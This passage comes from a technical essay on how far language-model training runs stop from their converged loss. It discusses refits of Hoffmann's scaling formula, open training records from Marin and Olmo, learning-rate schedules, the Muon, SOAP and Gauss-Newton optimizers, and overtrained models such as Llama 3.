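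This affects the 10 percent figure, which is the ratio of the size exponent to the training exponent. If the size exponent were 0.152 and the training exponent stayed at 0.76, the same derivation would put the loss at the stopping point 20 percent above the converged loss. This suggests that the choice of what counts as a parameter could double the gap, though 20 percent isn't a real estimate because the calculation changes only one of the exponents.

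### How well the refit holds up

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues had a smaller error than the published constants on 90 percent of the runs. Most of the difference came from rounding. The unrounded constants still fitted clearly worse than the refit because the original fitting program had stopped early. The early stop also made the original results look far too precise. The original paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original paper had a little over 400. The refit's interval is roughly fifty times wider.

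The refit matches the data more closely, but a better reason to prefer it is that it agrees with two other estimates of the compute-optimal split. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. They took the lowest loss at each compute budget from a large set of training curves, they trained models of different sizes on the same budget and found the size with the lowest loss, and they used the original formula. For a model of 67 billion parameters, these methods gave 1.5, 1.7 and 4.1 trillion tokens respectively. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the first two. At the optimal split, α times the size term equals β times the training term, whatever the floor is. Finding that split by experiment therefore gives some information about the gap relative to the size term without a guess about the entropy of text, but it doesn't determine how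 large either term is.

The main refit leaves out five runs, which is a weak point because the estimated gap depends on them. They had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than runs with similar compute, for unknown reasons. Including them moves β from 0.366 to 0.452 and cuts the estimated gap for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, almost in half. It also makes the fit much less certain, with a standard error for B of 61,650 on an estimate of 12,530. Leaving out a few odd runs is defensible, and no compute-optimal run resembles them.

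Schaeffer and colleagues tested the fit to the same reconstructed data in a different way. They noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper don't match its listed architectures and could be read in three ways, up to 15.2 percent apart. The fitted constants and the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter barely changed with the reading. They then deliberately distorted the counts by adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model, up to about 40 million (the smallest model has 42 million). This moved the floor from 1.565 to 1.897 nats and the size exponent from 0.199 to 0.481, while B and β stayed within their error bars.

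The training term depends only on B and β, so this result is fairly reassuring about the gap in nats. It is less reassuring about the converged loss, because the floor is the largest part of that loss and can move by a third of a nat when the counts are off. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's prescription, and their evidence supports this for the 20-to-1 ratio. But every version of their test uses the same formula and the same losses, read from the same plot, so it can't detect an error in either.

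### Fits that match the data equally well

In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei raised the most serious challenge to the extrapolation by asking how different two fits can be while matching the data equally well. They took four published collections of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed and one from Meta's Llama 3 models. For each, they fitted the five constants of the standard formula in the usual way, searching from 3,125 starting points and keeping the best result. They then looked for other sets of constants with error as low or lower, and picked the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The amounts of compute that these two fits predicted for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

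Large differences in compute correspond to small differences in loss. On the main refit, scaling up from Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.06 nats with 14 times the compute and by about 0.09 nats with 146 times. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that estimates of a model's final loss from equally good fits can differ by about as much as the whole convergence gap on that refit.

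Part of the spread comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a search that divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any constants in a box could have, and discards the boxes that can't beat the best fit so far. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the error, and the standard procedure's error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. When the standard fit is that poor, many other mediocre fits match its error, so better optimization would narrow the range but not eliminate it. In an artificial dataset, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum error still differed by a factor of 75 in predicted compute. For the five-constant formula on real data, a guaranteed range would have taken more computation than they could run, so the range of 14 to 146 comes from an ordinary search, and the true range may be wider but not narrower.

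The range also isn't a confidence interval. It contains the most extreme fits that pass a test, without showing how probable they are, and it doesn't account for random differences between training runs. Bootstrap standard errors, such as the 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues got for the floor, measure how much the best fit would change with a different sample of runs. Any estimate of a converged loss has both kinds of uncertainty.

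### A loss that nobody has observed

The final loss of any finished run is an upper limit on the converged loss for its model size and recipe, because training on more fresh text should only lower it. The run doesn't set a lower limit, because a loss curve whose decline has slowed could converge just below its final value or well below it. The estimate of the remaining gap depends entirely on the shape assumed for the rest of the curve.

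The fits disagree more the further they extrapolate beyond the observed runs. For doubling Chinchilla's tokens, the unrounded original constants predict an improvement of 0.025 nats, the main refit 0.017 and the refit with five more runs 0.011. For ten times the tokens, they predict 0.068, 0.043 and 0.026, and for unlimited tokens 0.142, 0.075 and 0.041. The largest estimate is 2.3 times the smallest for a doubling and 3.5 times the smallest for unlimited tokens. A developer can check a prediction about one more doubling by training a model for twice as long, but checking one about unlimited tokens means extending the run until almost no further improvement is possible.

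The estimate also assumes that β stays the same all the way to convergence. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Other researchers have used formulas in which the size and training terms interact instead of adding, which would change how the gap depends on model size. So for a compute-optimal run at about Chinchilla's scale, 4 percent is a reasonable central estimate of the convergence gap, and anything from 2 to 8 percent is consistent with some published fit. The percentage is probably smaller for larger models.

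A direct test is more plausible for small models. If the training term doesn't depend on model size, a model with 100 million parameters would need about 350 trillion tokens to get within 0.01 nats of its converged loss under the main refit. That would take only about a third of Chinchilla's training compute. The obstacle is finding enough text, because the run would need about 250 times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on, with none repeated.

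## What published loss curves show, and what better optimization would still gain

The converged loss can only be extrapolated, so the closest thing to direct evidence is the loss curves of ordinary runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish these curves for their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell how fast the loss was falling when those runs ended. Open projects publish theirs, including the mistakes. Their records show that the end of a loss curve depends heavily on the learning rate. Lowering the rate makes the loss drop and then level off, whether or not it is close to the converged loss.

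### Runs with open records

Marin is an open project that trains language models and documents its decisions. Its 8-billion-parameter model has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 12.75 trillion tokens. The team decided on the learning rate schedule as it went. Apart from short test decays, they kept the rate high for 3.78 trillion tokens, then lowered it tenfold over the next trillion because they were running out of text. When more computer time became available, they raised the rate again, switched to a new corpus and continued to 11.1 trillion tokens. A final decay lowered the rate to a hundredth of its peak.

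Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had early spikes in the loss that clipping large gradients did not remove. At 80,000 steps, the team stopped the spikes by adding normalization to the attention layers, which raised the loss for about 10 billion tokens before it recovered. The team lowered the learning rate over the last 32,000 of 192,000 steps.

Marin also trained Delphi, a suite of models that follow one recipe at different compute budgets. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The table lists these runs alongside the smaller Olmo 3 model. After that model's cosine schedule ended, Ettinger and colleagues trained it further in a shorter stage with a linear decay.

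| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | End of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 850 | Cosine to a tenth of the peak, then 100 billion tokens of linear decay |
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 1,600 | Linear decay to 1% of the peak over 1.34 trillion tokens, then a short stretch at that rate |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.44 trillion | 200 | Linear decay over 1.07 trillion tokens |
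| Delphi | 25 billion | 0.63 trillion | 25 | Linear decay to zero over 0.13 trillion tokens |

These teams present their losses mainly as plots, and absolute values mean little outside one project. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the Marin team had forecast a final loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, and that the run ended lower. Comparing that forecast with the 1.97 nats that the main refit predicts for Chinchilla doesn't show which model predicts better, because the text and the tokenizers differ.

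The Delphi team predicted the final loss of its largest run in advance, from smaller runs that used 300 times less compute, and was within 0.2 percent, or about 0.004 nats on a loss near 2. For a run with as many parameters and tokens, the main refit of Hoffmann's formula gives a convergence gap of about 0.10 nats, or 5 percent of the converged loss. That is about 25 times the forecast error. So scaling laws can predict the final loss of a compute-optimal run far more precisely than anyone knows its distance from convergence.

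### Why the loss drops and then stops

The loss of a model in training has two parts, which Marin's team calls the river and the hill. The river is the loss at the bottom of the valley where the weights currently are, and it falls slowly as the model learns. The hill is the extra loss from gradient noise, which pushes the weights up the valley's sides, and it grows with the learning rate. Lowering the rate shrinks the hill quickly because the weights are already close to the bottom, but the smaller steps also slow the model's progress down the river. The loss therefore drops sharply while the rate is falling and hardly changes once the rate is low.

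A hypothetical run shows how large the effect can be. It has the toy curve's converged loss of 1.90 and exponent of 0.37. The hill adds 0.05 nats at the full learning rate, and both the hill and the speed of progress down the river are assumed to be proportional to the rate. The developers hold the rate constant for 80 percent of the planned run, lower it linearly to 1 percent of its peak, and then keep training at that rate for an extra fifth of the run's length.

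| Point in the run | Learning rate (share of peak) | River (nats) | Hill (nats) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 2.008 | 0.050 | 2.058 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 1.993 | 0.050 | 2.043 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 1.984 | 0.050 | 2.034 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 1.981 | 0.025 | 2.006 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1.980 | below 0.001 | 1.980 |
| 1.2 | 1% | 1.980 | below 0.001 | 1.980 |

Between points 0.6 and 0.8, the last quarter of the constant phase, the loss falls by 0.009 nats. During the decay, which lasts just as long, it falls by more than 0.05 nats, and nearly all of that drop comes from the hill. While the model coasts, the loss falls by less than 0.0001 nats. The run looks converged at 1.980 on a plot, but it is still 0.08 nats above its converged loss. If the developers had spent the extra fifth at the full rate and then started the decay, the loss would have levelled off at 1.975.

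Marin's 8-billion-parameter run shows the same behaviour. The team tracked it by keeping a running average of the weights over recent steps, which cancels much of their random movement. On a validation set of web text, the averaged model's loss was lower than the unaveraged model's by about 0.015 bits per byte, or roughly 0.045 nats per token at 4.3 characters per token. The difference barely changed over trillions of tokens, except when the team changed the learning rate or the data. This observed difference is more than half the size of the convergence gap that the main refit extrapolates for Chinchilla, but it has nothing to do with how much the model has left to learn.

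The loss was still falling steadily at the end of the final learning rate decay, which suggested to the team that the model could improve further even at a very low rate. They continued training from 12.4 to 12.7 trillion tokens with the rate held fixed, and the loss curve flattened sharply. Much of the earlier decline had evidently come from lowering the learning rate.

An earlier stage of the run shows that a model can leave such a plateau. After the first decay ended at 4.78 trillion tokens, the team raised the learning rate tenfold over 2,000 steps. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the decay. The training data changed at the same time, so this slight improvement is weak evidence by itself. But the model then trained on another 8 trillion tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 65.3 percent after the first decay to 67.6 percent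 at the end of the run. The new data may also explain part of that rise.

The river and hill picture is a simplification, because real loss landscapes, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, aren't one smooth valley. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* calls the mechanisms behind the final drop in loss poorly understood. It also reports that the best shapes for the learning rate decay balance exploring new parameter settings against settling into the current one.

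### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay

A cosine schedule spreads the drop in loss from learning rate decay over much of the run. If the schedule ends at zero, the learning rate is already down to about 15 percent of its peak three quarters of the way through, so most of the extra loss caused by a high learning rate has gone. The loss curve bends smoothly into its plateau, which makes the plateau look like the natural end of learning. With warmup-stable-decay, the curve has a visible kink where the decay begins.

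Cosine and warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules seem to end at similar losses. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* sums up one of the project's comparisons as "Cosine is best. High LR [learning rate] is important. WSD isn't terrible". The main advantage of WSD's constant phase is that developers can copy a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) at any time and run a short decay on the copy to see how good the model has become, while the original continues training at the full learning rate.

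*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used this method on a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate after warm-up and saved a checkpoint every 5,000 to 10,000 steps. They then trained copies of these checkpoints for another 5 billion tokens each while lowering the rate to zero, which they call annealing "to convergence". One run therefore produced a series of "converged" models with different amounts of pretraining. Convergence here must mean that the weights have stopped moving, since a given model and recipe have only one converged loss and these models can't all have reached it.

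A short learning rate decay may also remove only part of the extra loss caused by a high learning rate. In the first phase of its 8-billion-parameter run, Marin lowered the rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to check progress. Worried that validation losses were hardly improving, the team switched to 2,000 steps in every 20,000. The share of training at a low rate stayed the same, but the loss dropped noticeably on text that resembled the training data. Part of the apparent stall had come from how the team measured progress.

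### What else moves the curve

Developers often change the training text when they lower the learning rate, which makes the late drop in loss hard to interpret. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes cooling down a model as lowering the rate while shifting to higher-quality data. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small model for European languages whose developers lowered the rate to zero over the last 10 percent of training and raised the share of high-quality text to 30 percent. The paper attributes the sharp drop in loss to the new text, which is easier to predict. The new text may explain part of the drop, but the falling rate would have lowered the loss anyway. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on 210 billion tokens from one mixture and lowered the rate to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps. The loss fell during those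 steps, as they had expected, even though the mixture stayed the same.

New training text can also raise the loss on a validation set. During Marin's first decay, the loss on the web-text set rose considerably, though the model did well on benchmarks. During the second, which used different training text, it fell a lot. The team suspects that small differences in formatting were responsible. In one earlier case, they traced rising validation losses to validation documents that ended in a space, which the training documents did not. As the learning rate fell, the model gave these spaces lower probability, so each one added more to the loss.

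Marin's 32-billion-parameter run shows why a validation loss is useful even when no text repeats. Near step 190,000, during the first attempt at a final learning-rate decay, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss did not move. A reader with only the training curve might have thought the model had suddenly changed. The cause was the shuffling method, which took documents from the corpus in a regular pattern and had evidently reached a stretch of similar ones. The shift disappeared when the team restarted the decay with a better shuffle and a cleaner set of mathematical texts.

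A rise in loss late in training isn't necessarily overfitting. When Marin lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-parameter model to 1 percent of the peak, the training loss slowly rose. The weights of the output layer were growing without limit, and a small penalty on the model's raw output scores stopped it.

Larger batches average out more of the gradient noise, which reduces the extra loss it causes without any extra learning. When Marin tripled its batch size, it also raised the learning rate by about the square root of three, following a common rule meant to keep the random part of each update the same size. Arcee's *trinity large* reports that the company raised the batch size after 5 trillion tokens of a large run, and that the loss curve was smooth with "clear phase transitions". A change in batch size can produce such a transition.

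Smoothing a loss curve before plotting it hides spikes and makes the curve lag behind the actual loss. In the toy run above, a trailing average over the last 5 percent of the planned steps would show 1.987 nats at the end, when the loss is already 1.980. The plotted line would keep falling after the loss had levelled off, and a reader would think the model was still improving.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual tokens and finds that it tends to drop from one level to a lower one within a limited stretch of training. These drops come at widely different times for different tokens. The paper's examples were chosen for their clear signal, but they are consistent with a smooth total loss curve that is the sum of many small, fairly sudden gains. If so, a model could still be learning a lot about rare things while its loss curve is nearly flat.

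### Too little text, or poor use of it

A convergence gap can arise because the training text does not contain enough information to determine the best weights, which only more text would fix. It can also arise because the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) extracts less from the text than another rule would. Hoffmann's training term, B/D^β, covers both causes because it only describes how the final loss depended on the number of tokens with one particular optimizer.

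Researchers can separate the causes by holding the text and the architecture fixed and changing the optimizer. Such studies usually report savings in steps or tokens, which sound large, but the equivalent reductions in loss are much smaller. An optimizer that reaches every loss with half the tokens is equivalent to doubling D, which would lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.017 nats according to the main refit. One that needs a third fewer tokens would lower it by about 0.010 nats. These figures are extrapolated from the fit and assume that the converged loss stays the same.

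### Muon and SOAP

AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, without using the matrix structure of the weights. Two newer optimizers, SOAP and Muon, use that structure. SOAP finds combinations of rows and columns whose gradients tend to vary together, applies Adam's scaling to each combination as a separate coordinate, and converts the result back. In the update for a matrix, a few directions usually dominate, and Muon rescales the update so that all directions have about the same size. According to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon was designed for speed competitions on a small model, and AdamW still handles some parts of the network, including the large embedding and output layers.

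Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran the most relevant large-scale test in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, training several models of up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token) on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP both reached a lower training loss than AdamW, and a variant of SOAP did slightly better than Muon. The advantage over AdamW was clearest with large batches. AdamW had a smaller critical batch size, the size beyond which doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps needed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon ended with a lower loss than AdamW even though it took far fewer steps, using batches twice as large for most of the run.

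The benchmark differences between Muon and AdamW were small and uneven. On a 30-billion-parameter model with equal batch sizes, Muon scored 73.7 percent on MMLU against AdamW's 73.4. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon was ahead on coding, averaging 63.5 against 59.0, but behind on mathematics, with 80.8 against 84.0. The Muon run on the larger model also started with small batches and increased them, which the AdamW run did not, so the optimizer may not account for all of the difference.

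Results on small models don't always carry over to larger ones. Khona and colleagues found that the standard version of SOAP updates its coordinates only about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient when it does. This caused oscillations that eventually died down in a model with 621 million parameters, but made training diverge in one with 8 billion. Updating the coordinates at every step with current gradients fixed the problem but took more computation. The researchers did not systematically tune a small constant known to affect the stability of all three optimizers.

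Claimed speedups also depend on how well researchers tune the baseline. Marin's *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared ten optimizers and concluded that the realistic speedup was significantly lower than claimed. If so, the gain for a run like Chinchilla is probably closer to 0.01 nats than 0.02, and may be smaller.

### How far a near-ideal optimizer could go

Muon and SOAP only approximate the curvature of the loss, so a better approximation might do much more. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested this with the Gauss-Newton method, which is too expensive to use directly on large models. Each step has four parts:

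1. Replace the model by a linear approximation around its current weights.
2. Replace the loss on that linear model by a quadratic one, which has a bowl shape and a clear minimum.
3. Search for the minimum with many small updates, for which they used Muon.
4. Move the real weights towards that minimum, trying several distances and keeping the best.

The study trained models with 45 and 150 million parameters on web text. Every run started from a checkpoint that AdamW had trained on 5 percent of the compute-optimal number of tokens. One experiment used batches so large that a further increase would hardly reduce the number of steps, and measured how many steps each optimizer needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25 nats. Gauss-Newton took 54 steps, SOAP took 292, or 5.4 times as many, and Muon took about 16 times as many. A simpler version of Gauss-Newton that treats each layer separately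 took 78 steps, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on how the layers interact.

But each step in this experiment processes 240 million tokens, so 54 steps use about 13 billion, more than four times the 3 billion that are compute-optimal for the larger model. Each step also contains roughly 1,800 small Muon updates, assuming the paper's batch settings for that model. The reduction in steps matters to a developer with thousands of chips working in parallel, who wants to finish sooner and can use more text per step.

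The experiment most relevant to the convergence gap held the text fixed at 3 billion tokens and varied the batch size. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP ended at about the same loss. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached 3.45 nats in 20 steps, while AdamW finished above 4.4. AdamW had reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Near-exact curvature therefore prevented most of the damage from huge batches, but at ordinary batch sizes it lowered the loss no further than SOAP did.

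This is some evidence that, at ordinary batch sizes, most of the remaining gap is due to too little text. The evidence is limited because each Gauss-Newton step uses Muon for its inner search, so Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon with very small batches as the best result their method could match. Their experiments didn't test whether another optimizer could learn more from each token than small-batch Muon. The researchers also suspect that their inner search didn't find the exact minimum, and suggest that there may be better ways to use the curvature.

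The largest model in the Gauss-Newton study is about one-fiftieth the size of the active part of NVIDIA's largest. Larger models can probably use larger batches before losing efficiency, so exact curvature should start to help them at a different batch size. The fixed-text results make it unlikely that the 5.4-fold reduction in steps would carry over to tokens at Chinchilla's scale. If it did, the remaining gap under the main refit would be 0.040 nats instead of 0.075.

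A run with Muon may end at a lower loss than a run with another optimizer because it gets closer to the same converged loss, or because its own converged loss is lower. Distinguishing these would take runs of several lengths with each optimizer and a separate fit for each. Separating the converged loss from the remaining gap would be as hard in those fits as in the fits to Hoffmann's runs.

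## Models trained far past the compute-optimal point

Besides using a better optimizer, developers can bring a model closer to convergence by training it on more text. Many train their small models far past the compute-optimal amount, and researchers call such models overtrained. Overtrained doesn't mean overfitted, because with enough text a developer can overtrain a model without repeating any of it. Meta's Llama 3 8B, the best-known case, was trained on about 75 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. Models like it should be among the closest to their converged loss.

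### Paying more for training to pay less afterwards

The compute-optimal rule counts only the compute used in training. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the compute used to run the model afterwards. Training takes about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, and running the model takes about 2N per input or output token. They looked for the model size and number of training tokens that reach a given loss with the least total compute. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach that loss, but it uses less compute on every token it later processes.

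The effect on the convergence gap follows from their cost formula, by the same reasoning that gave the compute-optimal split. If D is the number of training tokens and I the number of tokens the model will process in use, the cheapest combination satisfies

α × size term = β × training term × (1 + I/3D)

If a model will get no use after training, its training should stop at the compute-optimal point. If it will process three times as many tokens in use as it saw in training, the loss due to limited training, relative to the loss due to limited model size, should be half what it is at that point. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore train closer to convergence.

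The savings grow with demand. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens can save 28 percent of all operations by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. The savings are larger in money than in operations, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training and 1 percent when generating text. At a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a model like Chinchilla takes 1.3 percent more operations than the design with the fewest operations, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest design. The calculation requires developers to forecast demand before training, which they may not be able to do well.

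Repeated sampling pushes the optimum further toward smaller models trained longer. If a program or a person can check answers, a model can try a problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed one compute budget for training and another for answering. Because a model half the size gets twice as many attempts, they added a term to Hoffmann's formula that shrinks as k grows. At the optimum, β times the training term equals α times the size term minus a positive amount for the attempts lost by making the model larger, so the convergence gap is smaller than in a compute-optimal run.

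The formula was fitted to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, every model had the same training budget and the same budget for answering. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9 percent of the problems, while the compute-optimal model had 455 million and solved 27.3 percent. The budgets work out to about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 attempts per problem for the smaller model, and about 21 tokens per parameter and two attempts for the larger one. The best overtrained model, with between 37 and 149 million parameters, also beat the compute-optimal one on each of the other seven tasks, though on some of them both scores were close to zero (1.4 against 0.3 percent on OpenBookQA). The forecasts for large models are speculative because they extend the fit from about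 10^19 operations to 10^25.

### Llama 3

In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Meta (2024) wrote that about 200 billion tokens would be compute-optimal for the 8-billion-parameter model, but that both models continued to improve "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion. This means that each doubling of the tokens improves performance by about the same amount, and going from 200 billion to 15 trillion takes a little over six doublings. Meta acknowledged that a larger model could match these with less training compute, but said that developers generally prefer small models because they are much more efficient to run.

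Meta made this claim about performance, after describing scaling laws for benchmark scores, and its announcement gives no loss curve. The distinction between performance and loss matters. Loss can't fall by the same amount with every doubling of training tokens forever, because it would eventually go below the entropy floor. Under the main refit of Hoffmann's formula, the first doubling from 200 billion tokens lowers the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.034 nats, and the last doubling before 15 trillion lowers it by 0.009.

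Benchmark scores can keep climbing while the loss flattens. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that the average error on 17 tasks follows ε − k·exp(−γL), where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Under this formula, the same reduction in loss removes more errors when the loss is low. Sardana and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models. Steady benchmark gains are therefore good evidence that extra tokens were still useful, but they don't show how far the loss was from converging.

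Estimating that distance requires the fits. The table gives Llama 3 8B's dimensions under Besiroglu and colleagues' main refit and the unrounded original constants.

| Fit | Training tokens | Converged loss (nats) | Convergence gap (nats) | Gap as a share of converged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main refit | 200 billion | 1.99 | 0.153 | 7.7% |
| Main refit | 15 trillion | 1.99 | 0.032 | 1.6% |
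| Original, unrounded | 200 billion | 1.87 | 0.248 | 13.2% |
| Original, unrounded | 15 trillion | 1.87 | 0.072 | 3.9% |

These numbers are all extrapolations, because Hoffmann's runs rarely exceeded about 100 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875. The numbers are also for a model of this size trained with Hoffmann's text and tokenizer, so they are only a rough guide to Meta's loss curve.

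On the main refit, the 74- to 75-fold increase in tokens lowers the loss by 0.12 nats, from 2.14 to 2.02. That is only a 6 percent reduction, but a compute-optimal model would need about 33 billion parameters and 660 billion tokens to reach the same loss. Training that model would take less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, but running it would take four times as many operations per token. By Sardana's operation counts, Llama 3 8B therefore uses less compute in total, including training, after about 12 trillion tokens of use. Even with unlimited training text, an 8-billion-parameter model could not match the loss of a compute-optimal model with more than about 53 billion parameters.

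*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, which Meta's scaling laws suggested was approximately compute-optimal. On the main refit, this model stops 0.031 nats, or 1.7 percent, above its converged loss. This is almost exactly the same gap as for the 8-billion-parameter model, although that model is overtrained by a factor of 75.

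The gaps match because the formula's training term depends only on the number of tokens, which was nearly the same for both models. Their size terms differ, at 0.173 nats for the small model and 0.044 for the large one. If the formula is right, tokens per parameter measures how far a run is from the compute-optimal split, while the total number of tokens determines how far, in nats, the run is from convergence. A formula in which size and training interact could give a different answer.

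### Undertrained by a factor of 100 to 1,000

After the Llama 3 release, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to Meta's finding by suggesting that most language models then in use were "significantly undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more" and nowhere near convergence (The Decoder, *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*).

If the factor refers to tokens, it is reasonable for small models. Under the main refit, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens would need about 265 times as many to come within 1 percent of its converged loss. But the factor depends heavily on the model and on how close to its converged loss it must come. Chinchilla would need about 43 times its tokens to come within 1 percent, and Llama 3 8B about 3.5 times. Requiring 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would multiply each of these factors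 by more than 500.

This large increase in tokens corresponds to a much smaller change in loss. For the same 8-billion-parameter model at 200 billion tokens, training on 100 times as many tokens would cut the gap from 7.7 percent to 1.4 percent and lower the loss by 0.125 nats, which would raise the typical probability of the right token by about 13 percent in relative terms. Training on 1,000 times as many would cut the gap to 0.6 percent and lower the loss by 0.141 nats in total, so the last tenfold increase would raise that probability by less than 2 percent.

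Meta's observation supports Karpathy's claim up to a factor of about 75, where performance was still improving. It isn't direct evidence about factors of 1,000.

### Tokens per parameter in open models

Developers of open models have chosen very different ratios. The table includes models from earlier sections, and the last column applies the main refit to each model's dimensions. The token counts for Llama 2 and the Gemma models come from Roberts and colleagues.

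| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extrapolated gap (share of converged loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1.6% |
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 1,600 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 | 2.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 850 | 2.2% |
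| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.7% |

The ratios vary by a factor of almost 50, but the estimated gaps vary only by a factor of two. Within a family, developers often train every size on about the same amount of text, so the smallest model ends up with the highest ratio. Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), a newsletter article from release day, interpreted Meta's approach to mean that developers should train on all the data they have or fall behind. It also noted that the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models had different data cutoffs, March and December 2023, so they probably were not trained on exactly the same text.

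The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. Marin's model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, had a training budget of about 10^23 operations. If that means six operations per active parameter per token, the model saw about a trillion tokens, which is 65 per active parameter and 8 per parameter in total. If NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model, with 8 billion active, was trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, the range used across the company's optimizer tests, it saw 125 to 375 tokens per active parameter and 14 to 42 per parameter in total. Both models look overtrained when only active parameters are counted, but Marin's looks undertrained when all parameters are counted. The active count determines how much compute training takes, but it isn't obvious which count belongs in the size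 term of Hoffmann's formula, which came from models that use all their parameters on every token.

Developers of closed models generally don't publish parameter or token counts. Roberts and colleagues say that developers use Chinchilla scaling for flagship models and deliberately overtrain the smaller models in a family. If closed developers do the same, their smaller models have more training tokens per parameter than their flagships. However, heavy use of a flagship is also a reason to overtrain it, and outsiders can't tell how much this influences developers.

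### Whether the fits hold for overtrained models

To test scaling laws on overtrained models, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter and never repeating text. For each ratio of tokens to parameters, they plotted the loss above the fitted floor against training compute on logarithmic axes. The lines were parallel, so overtraining at a given ratio made runs less efficient by a constant factor but did not change how quickly the loss fell with compute.

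Hoffmann's formula predicts this if the exponents α and β are equal, as Gadre and colleagues assumed. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter and C the training compute. The formula becomes

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where η is half of α. The first term in the brackets comes from the size term and the second from the training term. For a fixed amount of compute, increasing M therefore raises the size term and lowers the training term. With α at about 0.35, going from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter cuts the training term from rough equality with the size term to less than a third of it.

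The fit needed only five runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained a model with 11 million parameters on 320 tokens per parameter. From these, the researchers predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took more than 300 times as much compute as the fitting runs. This tests how loss behaves under overtraining, but only at the end of a run, not at convergence.

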